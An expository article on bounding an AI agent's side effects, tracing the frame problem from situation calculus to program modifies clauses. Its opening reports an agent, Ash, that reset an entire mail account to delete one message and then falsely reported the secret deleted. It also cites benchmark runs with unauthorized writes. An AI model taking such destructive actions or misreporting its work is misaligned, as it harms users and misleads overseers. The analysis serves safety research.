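# Specifying what an AI agent's action must leave unchanged: side-effect bounds and the frame problem

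## What a bound on side effects is

An AI agent is a program, usually a language model connected to tools such as a mail client or a command line. People who give it instructions say what they want changed but rarely say what should stay the same. A side effect is a change that an action causes beyond what the task asked for, whether harmful or not. A side-effect bound is a requirement on what an action may change or must leave unchanged. Whether anyone can write such a bound completely is an old question. Logicians encountered it as the frame problem, the problem of stating an action's non-effects without listing them one by one. Philosophers later used the same name for the wider puzzle of how an agent could know which facts its action bears on.

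In February 2026 an agent called Ash wiped out its own mail setup while trying to delete a single email. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports this as one of eleven cases from two weeks in which twenty researchers probed a group of agents for weaknesses. Ash's owner was Chris Wendler, but it was Natalie Shapira who emailed it a fictional password, asked it to keep the secret, and then asked it to delete the message. Ash's mail program had no delete command, so Ash listed alternatives, including resetting the whole account, and noted that a reset "would delete ALL emails, not just one". Shapira chose the reset and confirmed when Ash asked again, and Ash ran it.

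The reset erased the local mail configuration, which the researchers had struggled to get working, and Ash lost access to its mail until Wendler reinstalled everything by hand. Ash had reported the secret deleted, but Wendler found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's server, which the local reset had not touched. Shapira had asked for the removal of one message, and no instruction had mentioned that the mail connection should keep working.

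Shapira and colleagues compare this to the frame problem. In their reading, the agent did not understand how its action would affect the wider system, including the owner's use of the mail account. That is part of the explanation, but Ash had written before acting that a reset would destroy far more than the one email. Although this forecast was wrong in its details, it would have been enough to stop a careful assistant. Ash also lacked a rule for counting the predicted damage against the reset.

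### States, fluents and actions

To say what an action changed, we need a way to describe the world before and after it. A fluent is a fact or quantity that can differ from one state to the next, such as a meeting's time. A state gives each fluent a value, and the state vocabulary is the list of fluents used to describe states. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard notation δ(s, a) for the state that results from doing action a in state s. δ(s, a) is undefined if a is impossible in s.

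In the example used throughout, a user tells an agent to cancel the planning meeting on 12 May. The meeting takes place every Tuesday, and the calendar shows it on 5, 12, 19 and 26 May.

| Fluent | What it records | Value before the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| `cancelled(d)` | whether the meeting on date d is off | false for all four dates |
| `time(d)` | the starting time on date d | 10:00 |
| `title` | the name of the whole series | Planning |
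| `room(d)` | the room on date d | 204 |
| `guests(d)` | the people invited on date d | Ana and Ben |
| `notified(p)` | whether person p has received a notice of a change | false for both guests |

The agent has four actions. `cancel(d)` makes `cancelled(d)` true, `move(d,t)` sets the time on date d to t, and `assignRoom(d,r)` sets the room on date d to r. `rename(n)` sets the title to n, and because the title belongs to the whole series, the new title appears on all four dates. With four dates and two guests, there are 19 fluents. The user asked for a change to one of them, `cancelled(12 May)`.

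Klassen and colleagues define a side effect of a plan as any resulting change to the state "that was not prescribed explicitly as part of the goal". If the goal is to cancel 12 May and the agent also cancels 19 and 26 May, it has caused two side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets, includes a similar case in which the agent cancels the date the user named and then the series. A checker that tests only whether the named date is cancelled would pass this run. The benchmark therefore specifies the goal separately from an authorization set, the explicit list of writes a user has permitted for a task. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% also contained writes outside that set.

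What the definition counts as a side effect depends on how the state is written down. Klassen and colleagues work in STRIPS, a planning language in which a state is the set of facts that are true. Each action has a list of facts to add and a list to delete, and all other facts persist. A goal is a set of facts that should hold at the end. Their formal definition counts as a side effect any fact that has become true without being in the goal, and any fact that has stopped being true. If the user had asked the agent to move the meeting to 11:00, the fact "the meeting is at 10:00" would stop being true, and the definition would count this as a side effect even though the user wanted it. Describing the same calendar with `time(d)` as one fluent with a value, as in the table, avoids this problem.

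A side effect need not be harmful to meet the definition, although the term entered AI safety through examples chosen for their harm. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and so knocks over a vase on the way. They suggested that the designer should have specified something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They also gave a reason to be wary of side effects in general: the present state may reflect what people want, so a change nobody asked for is more likely to make matters worse than better. That argument is about averages, and a particular side effect can be good or bad, or good for some and bad for others. Klassen and colleagues describe a robot whose plan ends with a screwdriver in its possession, which is convenient for the robot but a nuisance for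 everyone else who needs the screwdriver. Once the vocabulary is fixed, whether a fluent has changed does not depend on who is asked, unlike whether the change is harmful.

A side-effect bound can now take a precise form. Let F be the state vocabulary and M the set of fluents that the action may change. The bound is:

f(δ(s, a)) = f(s) for every fluent f in F that is not in M.

In words, everything outside M has the same value after the action as before it. For the meeting, M contains only `cancelled(12 May)`, so the other 18 fluents must keep their values. A looser bound might protect only the room and the guests, or limit the total amount of change.

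### Predicting and requiring

A side-effect bound is an order about what an action must leave unchanged, whereas the frame problem in logic concerns descriptions of what an action does leave unchanged. The same sentence can serve as either. "Cancelling a date leaves the room booking alone" could describe what the calendar software does, or it could be a manager's order to whoever does the cancelling. If the booking disappears, the description was false, but the order was still sound and somebody broke it.

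Software engineers have long kept the two apart. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, borrows terms from grammar: a statement in the indicative mood describes what holds in the environment whatever the machine does, and a statement in the optative mood expresses what the customer wants the machine to bring about. Jackson writes the relation between them as

E, S ⊢ R.

Here R is the requirement, S specifies the machine's behavior at its interface with the environment, and E describes the environment. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S, without further knowledge of the environment.

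Jackson's own example is a lift, where the requirement is that the car stop at the floor. The machine can only switch a motor and read a sensor, and its specification is to switch the motor off when the sensor at the floor comes on. This satisfies the requirement because of how the equipment behaves. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it halts a quarter of an inch short, which is close enough. If worn brakes let the car run on for 14 inches, the machine still meets its specification, but the car overshoots the floor by 5.75 inches.

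The meeting works the same way. Let R be the requirement that `room(12 May)` stays at 204, and let S be the agent's plan to call `cancel(12 May)` and stop. To tell whether S satisfies R, one also needs E, a description of what the calendar does with the room when a date is cancelled, because some calendars keep the booking and others release it.

Without prediction, a bound can be checked only after the agent has acted. Anyone with copies of the calendar from before and after can compare the 18 fluents one at a time. That may be good enough for a room booking, since the agent can book the room again, but the agent can't take back a notice that has reached Ana's inbox. To stop an agent from breaking a bound, somebody has to know the effects of its action before they happen.

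The text of a command is often a poor guide to its side effects. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks a coding agent to clear out old build files and compile a project again. The agent proposes the command `make clean && make`. What "clean" does depends on a file in the project folder, so the same command may delete only the build files in one folder but the source code and the project's history in another. An approver who reads only the command can't tell these cases apart. Wu and colleagues run the command in a sandbox that they can roll back, and judge what it did there. This removes the need to predict the command's effects, but only those that stay inside the sandbox.

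Some rules can be enforced without knowing an action's effects. A filter can enforce "Never call `rename`", for example, by reading the agent's output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, says that without a model of the world, one can verify how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but not what the outputs lead to. The ban on `rename` protects the title only if no other command can change it, which is again a claim about the calendar rather than the agent's output.

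So errors in prediction become errors in checking. *ProRAC* (2025), which describes a method for having language models work out the effects of actions, reports that when an action affects several objects at once, the models sometimes update some of the objects and overlook the rest. The best model in those tests was DeepSeek-V3, which newer systems now far outperform, so such errors may be rarer today. An agent that makes one can mistakenly judge that its action stays within the bound, and then break the bound by carrying it out.

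### Three senses of "complete"

The strict bound allows only the fluent `cancelled(12 May)` to change. Whether the bound is complete depends on what it is supposed to cover.

A bound is complete over the declared state vocabulary if it settles whether each fluent on the list may change. The strict bound does this in one line, because "no other fluent" covers the remaining 18 without naming them. An instruction to keep the time, the room and the guests as they are would be incomplete, because it doesn't settle whether the title may change. The "no other fluent" wording also helps people who have never seen the full list. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise point out that when software learns its description of the world from data, the person who sets the goal may not know which fluents exist, and so may not know how to specify everything they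 want.

Completeness over indirect effects is harder to achieve. A ramification is an indirect effect that a constraint or rule in the environment produces and the action's description does not name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard and, with it, a spoon that was resting in the cup. Suppose the calendar server emails every guest whenever a date is cancelled. The description of `cancel(d)` lists only its effect on `cancelled(d)`, so an agent that compares this description with the strict bound finds no conflict and cancels the date. This makes `notified(Ana)` and `notified(Ben)` true. The bound covered both fluents but did not include the rule that changes them.

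Telling the agent about the rule does not fully fix this. The agent now knows that `cancel(12 May)` sends two notices, which the bound forbids, but it has no other way to cancel the date, so it must break the bound or refuse the task. Most users would want the guests to hear that the meeting is off, so the sensible fix is to permit the notices. But someone has to decide that, and whoever wrote the bound without knowing about the server's rule did not know there was a decision to make.

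Finally, a bound can be complete over what people care about, and this one is not. Suppose the server sends no notices and Ben has attached two pages of notes to the 12 May meeting. Cancelling the date deletes the notes, but no fluent in the table stands for them, so all 18 protected fluents keep their values and the bound holds. The definition that Klassen and colleagues gave in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* counts only changes to the described state, so this loss is not a side effect under it. In the paper on learned models, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise changed the definition to cover any change in the real world that the plan causes and the goal did not prescribe, which includes the loss of the notes. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise also list a separate problem, which is that a person who sees an effect coming has no direct way to rule it out if the vocabulary has no term for it.

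Adding a fluent `notes(d)` would protect Ben's notes. But an agent that can represent a change may still not know whether anyone minds it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes an agent that can observe the scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that the scratch is undesirable. The strict bound avoids this problem by forbidding every change, which works until someone needs an exception, as with the notices to Ana and Ben. Someone then has to sort acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, and people do not always agree. For *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three annotators judged whether the user had authorized each of 106 writes that an agent might make in an office task. There was no clear majority on 28 of them.

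## Frame axioms: stating that a fact survives an action

A program could decide what to do by searching for a proof that some plan achieves its goal. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) sets out a language for such proofs, the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe a situation in full, so the calculus works with individual facts about it. Each fluent takes the situation as an extra argument, so at(p, x, s) means that person p is at place x in situation s. The function result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that follows when p performs action σ in s. It means the same as δ(s, a) but also names the person who acts.

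They tried the language on a plan to telephone someone by looking up the number in the phone book and then dialing it. Their premises were that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, that the other person is in the book and at home, that looking up a number tells the caller what it is, and that dialing the number of someone at home leads to a conversation. The conversation does not follow from these premises, although they seem complete. The caller has a telephone at the start, but the dialing happens in a later situation, after the lookup. The premises do not rule out that looking up the number made the telephone disappear or sent the other person out of the house.

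McCarthy and Hayes patched the proof by adding that a lookup leaves the caller's possessions and the other person's whereabouts as they were. They called such additions "quite ad hoc". A formula of this kind, which says that a given action does not change a given fluent, is a frame axiom. One for the calendar reads

room(e, δ(s, cancel(d))) = room(e, s).

In words, cancelling any date d leaves the room on every date e as it was.

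### Counting the axioms

McCarthy and Hayes warned that n actions and m fluents might require mn such conditions. The calendar has four kinds of action and six kinds of fluent, which makes 24 pairs. In four of these pairs, the action is meant to change the fluent: `cancel` changes `cancelled`, `move` changes `time`, `assignRoom` changes `room`, and `rename` changes `title`. Each of the other 20 pairs needs a frame axiom.

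Three of the four pairs with an effect also need a frame axiom. The effect axiom for `cancel(d)` establishes that date d is off afterwards, but it doesn't cover the other dates, so another axiom has to specify that cancelling 12 May does not cancel 19 May. `move` and `assignRoom` each need a similar axiom, but `rename` does not, because the series has only one title. In total, the four actions need 23 axioms for what they leave unchanged and 4 for their effects. With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, mn is 100,000, and nearly all of those axioms would be trivial.

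Many frame axioms are also false outside a simplified world. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, points out that in real life, while the caller is reading the phone book, the person they want to call may well go out. An axiom that this person is in the same place after every lookup would then be false, even though the lookup didn't cause them to leave.

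The word "frame" comes from a remedy that McCarthy and Hayes only sketched. They proposed attaching fluents to a frame and describing each action by the fluents it changes, "all others being presumed unchanged". They had in mind the assignment statement of a programming language, such as `location(p) := y`, which changes one variable. Anyone who knows the language knows that the others keep their values.

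The planning language STRIPS applies this idea through its rule that facts persist unless an action deletes them, known as the STRIPS assumption. This rule removes the need for frame axioms, but STRIPS treats any fact missing from its list of true facts as false, so a planner can't record that it is not yet known whether a room is free. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, accordingly restricts the early STRIPS approach to problems in which the agent can have complete information about the state. The assumption is also part of the program's update procedure, whereas logicians wanted a formula that they could use in proofs.

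### The law of inertia

They wanted to write down the law of inertia, the default rule that a fluent keeps its value unless something is known to change it. Ordinary logic can't express this rule because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a formula to a set of axioms never removes a conclusion that already followed.

Suppose that, under the axioms, `move` never changes a meeting's room. Someone then learns that the building closes at 18:00 and that moving a meeting past closing time releases its room. With this fact added, the axioms imply that a meeting in room 204 both keeps and loses the room when it is moved to 19:00. Any statement follows from a contradiction. The only fix is to rewrite the frame axiom so that it applies only to times before 18:00, and to rewrite it again for each new exception.

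Adding "unless something unusual happens" to a frame axiom avoids having to list the exceptions, but the axiom then cannot be used until somebody proves that nothing unusual happened. Ordinary logic does not allow that conclusion merely because no one has mentioned anything unusual.

McCarthy and Hayes met the same problem when they asked what could make the telephone plan fail. The page could be missing from the book, someone could have inked out the number, or the telephone system could be out of order. An axiom can exclude any one of these, but "we can think of as many additional difficulties as we wish". They proposed an operator, `normally`, that would let a conclusion stand unless a statement to the contrary was present. They warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless.

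By the 1980s there were several logics built for such defaults. John McCarthy's own was circumscription. It uses a predicate AB, for "abnormal", where AB(f, a, s) means that something about doing a in s makes the fact f stop being true. Inertia then becomes a single formula:

T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, a, s) → T(f, δ(s, a)).

Here T(f, s) means that f is true in s, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies". So a fact that is true before an action is true after it, unless the pair is abnormal. Nobody has to list the normal pairs, because circumscription assumes that as little as possible is abnormal. A model of the axioms is a way things could be that makes all the axioms true. Circumscription keeps only the minimal models, in which the set of abnormal cases can't shrink without breaking an axiom. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model.

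### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this on a very short story. A person is alive, somebody loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots the person. The two researchers worked at Yale, hence the name of the problem. They wrote four axioms:

1. The person is alive in the first situation, S0.
2. After a loading, the gun is loaded.
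3. If the gun is loaded, a shot leaves the person dead, and the shot is abnormal with respect to the person's being alive.
4. Facts persist unless they are abnormal (the inertia formula).

No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the gun should still be loaded after the wait and the person should die. The axioms have a minimal model in which this happens, but also one in which the person survives.

| Situation | Model in which the person dies | Model in which the person survives |
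|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after the shot | dead | alive |
| Only abnormality | AB(alive, shoot, S2) | AB(loaded, wait, S1) |

We build the model in which the person dies by working forward from S0, assuming at each step that things are normal wherever the axioms allow it. Loading does not affect whether the person is alive, so the person is alive in S1, and by axiom 2 the gun is loaded. Waiting changes neither fact, so both are still true in S2. Axiom 3 then forces an abnormality, because the shot kills the person.

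We get the other model by working backward from S3. If the shot was normal, meaning that it did not stop the person from being alive, then by axiom 3 the gun can't have been loaded in S2. But it was loaded in S1, so it stopped being loaded during the wait, which is an abnormality by axiom 4. The axioms allow this, even though the story doesn't explain how the gun came to be unloaded.

Each of the two models contains one abnormality. A model can't have zero, because the person would then be alive and the gun loaded in S2, and axiom 3 would produce an abnormality. Circumscription prefers one model over another only when its set of abnormalities is a proper subset of the other's, and neither set here is a subset of the other. It therefore keeps both models and supports only the conclusions that hold in both. As a result, the axioms don't determine whether the person is alive or dead after the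 shot.

People prefer the model in which the person dies because its abnormality comes as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott discussed two proposals, by Yoav Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz, for building this preference into a logic, but they were not impressed with what was left of circumscription. The original hope was that one simple addition to logic would pick out the right conclusions for every problem. If somebody must first work out which models to prefer and then find an axiom that selects them, the axiom adds little. They also doubted that the latest possible abnormality is always the best guess, since after a wait of several years one would expect the gun to be unloaded.

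The Yale example was weaker evidence against default reasoning than many people thought at the time. In 1980 Raymond Reiter had proposed a different rule: if a fact is true before an action, and can consistently be assumed true afterwards, conclude that it is. Lifschitz observes in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that the Yale example did not use this rule. Hanks and McDermott had restated the story in Reiter's logic but kept the abnormality predicate. Researchers later found that rules in the programming language Prolog correspond closely to Reiter's defaults, and software built on that connection made the 1980 rule practical.

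Circumscription also works if applied more carefully. Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, splits the theory in two and minimizes the effects of actions separately from the events of the story. No effects are listed for waiting (a sneeze in Shanahan's version), and because the effects are minimized without regard to how the story ends, the death can't be avoided by supposing that the gun became unloaded. In most of the cases that interest Shanahan, the result amounts to an ordinary formula stating that the listed effects are the only ones. Others had already written such a formula without default logic.

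### From explanations to successor state axioms

A frame axiom specifies what a given action leaves unchanged. In 1987, Andrew Haas proposed specifying instead which actions could have produced a given change, and Schubert developed the idea. In Schubert's example, a robot walks across a room holding an object B, and the task is to prove that it still holds B at the end. The proof uses an axiom stating that if the robot held an object before an action and does not hold it afterwards, the action was putting the object down or dropping it. If the robot no longer held B after walking, walking would have to be the same action as putting B down or dropping it. It is neither, so the robot still holds B. Schubert calls such formulas explanation closure axioms because they close the list of possible explanations for a change.

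This is ordinary logic, without defaults or minimal models. It saves writing because only a few actions can usually change a given fluent, while each action leaves a great many fluents unchanged. Schubert concedes that this claim is about how people naturally describe the world and probably can't be made fully precise.

Explanation closure is also more cautious than minimizing change. Suppose the robot drops a cup and nobody knows whether the cup is fragile. Minimizing change would imply that the cup did not break, and therefore that it was not fragile, which nobody had reason to believe. Schubert instead writes an axiom saying that if an object breaks, the robot dropped it. This leaves open whether the cup broke, but implies that if it did, the robot dropped it.

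Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, turned explanation closure into a recipe. The recipe starts from the effect axioms, and for `cancelled(d)` there is only one:

a = cancel(d) → cancelled(d, δ(s, a)).

Now assume that this is the only way a date can be called off, and that no action brings a cancelled date back. Two explanation closure axioms express this:

¬cancelled(d, s) ∧ cancelled(d, δ(s, a)) → a = cancel(d)

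cancelled(d, s) → cancelled(d, δ(s, a)).

The three formulas together are equivalent to a single one, where ≡ means "exactly when" and ∨ means "or":

cancelled(d, δ(s, a)) ≡ a = cancel(d) ∨ cancelled(d, s).

A date is off after an action exactly when the action cancelled it or it was off already. This is a successor state axiom, one formula per fluent that lists everything able to change it. Thielscher gives the general form for a fluent F that is either true or false:

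F(δ(s, a)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ [F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)].

The formula γ⁺ describes every case in which the action makes F true, and γ⁻ describes every case in which it makes F false. When neither is true, F(δ(s, a)) ≡ F(s), so F keeps its value. For `cancelled(d)`, γ⁺ is a = cancel(d), and γ⁻ is never true.

Fluents with values work in much the same way. The calendar needs six axioms, in which ∃u means "there is some u such that":

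| Fluent | Successor state axiom |
|---|---|
| `cancelled(d)` | cancelled(d, δ(s, a)) ≡ a = cancel(d) ∨ cancelled(d, s) |
| `time(d)` | time(d, δ(s, a)) = t ≡ a = move(d, t) ∨ [time(d, s) = t ∧ ¬∃u a = move(d, u)] |
| `room(d)` | room(d, δ(s, a)) = r ≡ a = assignRoom(d, r) ∨ [room(d, s) = r ∧ ¬∃u a = assignRoom(d, u)] |
| `title` | title(δ(s, a)) = n ≡ a = rename(n) ∨ [title(s) = n ∧ ¬∃u a = rename(u)] |
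| `guests(d)` | guests(d, δ(s, a)) = guests(d, s) |
| `notified(p)` | notified(p, δ(s, a)) ≡ notified(p, s) |

The old frame axioms all follow from these. If a is `rename(n)` in the first axiom, `cancelled(d)` keeps its value because renaming is not cancelling, so renaming the series cancels nothing. If a is `cancel(12 May)` and d is 19 May, the axiom allows a change only if cancelling 12 May is the same action as cancelling 19 May. These are different actions, so cancelling 12 May does not cancel 19 May.

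Both checks assume that actions with different names or different arguments are different actions. This assumption must also be stated, but a general pattern can generate the statements for any list of actions.

So six formulas do the work of the 23 frame axioms and the 4 effect axioms. They are also easier to keep up to date. Suppose the calendar gets a fifth action, `reinstate(d)`, which brings a cancelled date back. Under the old method, this would take an effect axiom, five frame axioms for the other kinds of fluent and one more for the other dates. Here only the axiom for `cancelled(d)` changes:

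cancelled(d, δ(s, a)) ≡ a = cancel(d) ∨ [cancelled(d, s) ∧ a ≠ reinstate(d)].

### Brief to write, slow to use

A short list of axioms can still take a long time to reason with. Thielscher separates the representational frame problem, the effort of writing down non-effects, from the inferential frame problem, the effort of computing them. The example is a murder in which a nephew pours milk into a cup of tea and offers it to his aunt, who drinks it and dies of poison. The nephew had no chance to poison the tea beforehand, so the poison must have been in the milk.

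To show that poisoned milk would have killed the aunt, a prover must show that she was alive when she drank. It starts from the fact that she was alive before the nephew poured the milk, and must apply the successor state axiom for being alive to show that she was still alive afterward. It must do the same for every other fact it needs and every action in between. Showing that 18 calendar fluents kept their values through ten unrelated actions would take 180 applications of an axiom.

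One remedy is to write an axiom for each action instead of each fluent, and apply it to a complete list of what is true. A single step then produces the complete list for the next situation. This is quick, but like STRIPS, it requires a complete description of the starting situation. Thielscher removes that requirement by representing the state as a single expression, with a variable standing for all unspecified facts. An action changes the part of the expression it affects, and the rest carries over to the next situation as a whole. The method covers actions with a definite outcome and finitely many effects.

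Another remedy is to leave old facts alone until somebody asks about them. Someone can find the room for 19 May after thirty actions by searching the log for an `assignRoom` on that date and using the original value if there is none. Researchers call this the "sleeping dog" strategy, and it is essentially what STRIPS does. Schubert showed that its answers are valid deductions given explanation closure axioms, although many had assumed that the strategy lay outside ordinary logic and that ordinary logic was bound to be slower.

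### What the solution assumes

With the six axioms, an agent can prove before acting that cancelling 12 May stays within the strict bound. The other three dates stay on, because cancelling 12 May is a different action from cancelling any of them. The four times, four rooms and the title stay the same, because `cancel` is a different action from `move`, `assignRoom` and `rename`. No action changes the four guest lists or the two notices, which are the rest of the 18 protected fluents. In Jackson's terms, the axioms supply E, the description of the environment, which together with the agent's plan implies the requirement.

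The axioms are complete over the declared state vocabulary, meaning that they determine, for every listed fluent and action, whether the action changes the fluent. Because of results like this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved". Reiter was more guarded in the paper's subtitle, which begins "a simple solution (sometimes)".

The solution works only if the listed actions are the only ones that happen, and if they happen one at a time. Lecture slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005) list both as limitations of the basic situation calculus, which cannot represent hidden actions by outsiders or two actions at once. A shared calendar does not meet these conditions. If Ben renames the series while the agent is cancelling a date, the title changes, although cancelling should leave it unchanged under the axiom for `title`. Schubert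 extends explanation closure to simple cases of several agents acting at once by treating their joint activity as one composite action. But the extension requires knowing who could be acting, and Schubert had no general method for deciding which agents could affect which fluents.

The recipe also requires each action to have a definite outcome. Shanahan discusses a variant of the shooting story in which someone spins the gun's chamber, as in Russian roulette, instead of waiting. The gun may or may not be loaded afterwards, so no formula of the form above can give its new state. Shanahan exempts the fluent from inertia after a spin, so that the gun is loaded in some models and not in others. An agent can then no longer prove that the fluent keeps its value, which is correct, but a strict bound on that fluent would rule out the spin. The recipe also assumes that there are no state constraints,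 such as a rule that a cancelled date has no room, because these produce indirect effects that the effect axioms do not list.

The hardest condition to check is that the effect axioms are complete. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, a later paper by Schubert, calls this the Generalized Completeness Assumption, which requires the known effect axioms to cover every way the changes of interest can happen. Reiter's recipe needs this assumption because "cancelling calls a date off" supports "only cancelling calls a date off" only if no effect axiom is missing. Even simple domains can fail to meet it. For instance, when a robot moves something, it is hard to write effect axioms that say which objects end up next to each other without describing the whole room in precise geometric detail. Schubert warns that anyone who treats an incomplete set of axioms as complete will infer that objects stayed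 next to each other when they didn't.

An omission therefore does more harm in a successor state axiom than in a list of frame axioms. When McCarthy and Hayes left out a frame axiom, they could not complete their proof, so they could see that something was missing. Under the axiom for `notified(p)`, none of the four actions sends a notice. That axiom is false on a calendar whose server emails the guests about cancellations, but the agent can still prove that it stays within the bound.

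## Modifies clauses: stating that nothing else changes

Programmers run into the same problem when they describe what a procedure, a named piece of a program, should do. The usual description is a contract made up of a precondition, which must hold when somebody calls the procedure, and a postcondition, which the procedure must make true by the time it finishes. The procedure's author has to satisfy the postcondition, and callers use it to predict what the procedure will do.

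Alex Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Reiter (1993) showed in *"And nothing else"* that these contracts can become long and hard to change, because the usual notation cannot express that a procedure changes nothing beyond what its author stated. A longer journal version followed in 1995.

### Loose and tight readings

One of their example procedures, `enrolInCourse`, puts student s in course c. In the simplified version below, size(c) is the number of students in the course, limit(c) is the number of places, and a prime marks a value after the procedure runs.

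Precondition: size(c) < limit(c) ∧ ¬enrolled(s, c)

Postcondition: enrolled′(s, c) ∧ size′(c) = size(c) + 1

On a loose reading, the postcondition states only the minimum that must change. A procedure that enrols Ana in Logic and also removes Ben from Ethics fulfils the contract, because the postcondition doesn't mention Ben or Ethics. On a tight reading, the contract also includes "and nothing else changes". Most people would read it tightly, but a proof checker has only the precondition and postcondition to work from.

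The difference matters when proving an invariant, a condition that every procedure must preserve. Suppose the invariant is that no course exceeds its limit, i.e. size(d) ≤ limit(d) for every course d. Ana enrols in Logic, which has 29 students and 30 places. The postcondition guarantees that Logic now has 30 students, but not that it still has 30 places, since the procedure could have cut the limit to 20. The procedure could also have changed the size of Ethics to any number. On the loose reading, the invariant therefore cannot be proved, even though any sensible program would preserve it.

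The tight reading adds three formulas:

enrolled′(t, d) ≡ enrolled(t, d), unless t = s and d = c

size′(d) = size(d), for every d other than c

limit′(d) = limit(d), for every d.

The proof is now short. For course c, the precondition requires the old size to be below the limit, so adding one student cannot push it over the limit, which has not changed. For every other course, the size and the limit are both unchanged.

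A loose contract can allow strange results. In *Extracting Frame Conditions from Operation Contracts*, Niemann, Hilken and colleagues model a phone with a procedure `playNextSong`. Its postcondition requires the song number to go up by one and the speaker to play the song with that number. The postcondition still holds if the phone gains a second speaker set to a different volume, a new song appears in the playlist and is the one now playing, and the owner's credit drops from 10 to 7.

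### Writing the tight reading down

Writing out a formula for every unchanged variable is tedious, and often impossible, because the author of a procedure may not know all the variables in the finished program. A modifies clause names what may change and so forbids every other change. In *Data groups*, Leino (1998) explains how the clause covers variables that its author has never seen. Suppose the author can see two variables, x and y, and writes `modifies x`. Someone later calls the procedure from a part of the program that also has a variable z. The clause then means that both y and z keep their values, because it applies to every variable the caller can see.

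Borgida (1992), in *The frame problem in object-oriented specifications*, had already sorted the available remedies into two families. One consists of abbreviations for frame axioms, and modifies clauses belong to it. The other builds persistence into the meaning of the specification language, for example through the assumption that things don't change unless they have to. Several specification languages offered some form of abbreviation by then, and current tools for checking programs still use them. With the syntax simplified, the frame of `enrolInCourse` looks like this:

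| Language | How an author states the frame |
|---|---|
| Z | `Δ` marks a group of variables that may change, and `Ξ` marks a group that stays the same |
| VDM | `wr enrolled, size` for what the procedure may write, `rd limit` for what it may only read |
| Larch | `modifies enrolled, size` |
| COLD | `MOD enrolled, size` |
| Dafny | ``modifies this`enrolled, this`size`` |
| JML, for Java programs | `assignable enrolled, size` |

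These clauses are coarser than the three formulas. Permission to modify `size` covers the size of every course, so the clause alone does not protect the size of Ethics. The author must either add to the postcondition that other courses keep their sizes, or store each course as a separate object and name only one in the clause. According to the reference manual for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a modifies clause can single out a field of an object but "unfortunately" not an element of an array, so authors have to write a formula for the unchanged elements instead.

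The languages also have different defaults when an author writes no clause. In Dafny, the procedure may then modify no existing objects, though it may always modify objects it creates. In JML, the default is `assignable \everything`, which allows a call to change any location in memory. According to the tutorial for OpenJML, a JML checker, "It is very difficult to prove anything" about a program that makes such a call.

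One missing modifies clause can prevent a checker from proving other procedures correct. In OpenJML's *Frame Conditions Exercises Key*, a procedure `determineMax` stores the larger of two numbers, x and y. Without a clause, the checker cannot prove that x is still 1 after the call. Adding `assignable maxValue` is not enough, because `determineMax` calls a second procedure to compare the numbers. That procedure also lacks a clause, so the checker must assume that it could have changed anything. OpenJML's *JML Reference Manual* says that preconditions and postconditions get most of the attention but that frame conditions "pose the most difficulty".

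To "modify" a field can mean to write to it or to leave it with a different value. Suppose an agent moves the 12 May meeting to 11:00 and then back to 10:00. The strict bound on the calendar compares the states before and after, so it counts this as no change. Dafny's clause would count it as a violation, because it forbids any write to a protected field, even one that stores the value already there. According to the Dafny manual, Ada/SPARK follows the same rule, while ACSL, a specification language for C, allows a temporary change as long as the procedure restores the old value. In JML, the clause forbids writes, but KeY, one of JML's tools, checks only for a different final value. Forbidding writes is the safer choice if Ben might look at the calendar while it shows 11:00. An agent's authorization set also lists writes.

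### Where lists of changes fail

Borgida and colleagues examined frame conditions in more complicated contracts. Problems arise when a procedure changes different things in different cases. Suppose `requestPlace(s, c)` enrols the student if the course has room and otherwise adds the student to a waiting list. Its clause must name the enrolments, the size and the waiting list, since the procedure may change any of them. But the clause then allows the procedure to alter enrolments even when the course is full. The postcondition has to rule this out case by case, which the clause was meant to make unnecessary. Niemann and colleagues describe an extension of the modeling language OCL that addresses this by letting an author write `modifiedOnly` inside one branch of a postcondition, so that each case has its own list.

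Joining two contracts can produce a contradiction. Say a student wants to drop Ethics and enrol in Logic in one step. A natural way to build the contract for `swapCourse` is to join the contracts for `dropCourse` and `enrolInCourse`. On the loose reading this works, and the student ends up out of Ethics and in Logic. On the tight reading, `dropCourse` requires the student to leave Ethics and every other enrolment to stay the same, while `enrolInCourse` requires the student to enter Logic and every other enrolment, including the one in Ethics, to stay the same, so no state satisfies both. A coarse clause such as `modifies enrolled, size` avoids the contradiction only by leaving every other student's enrolment unprotected.

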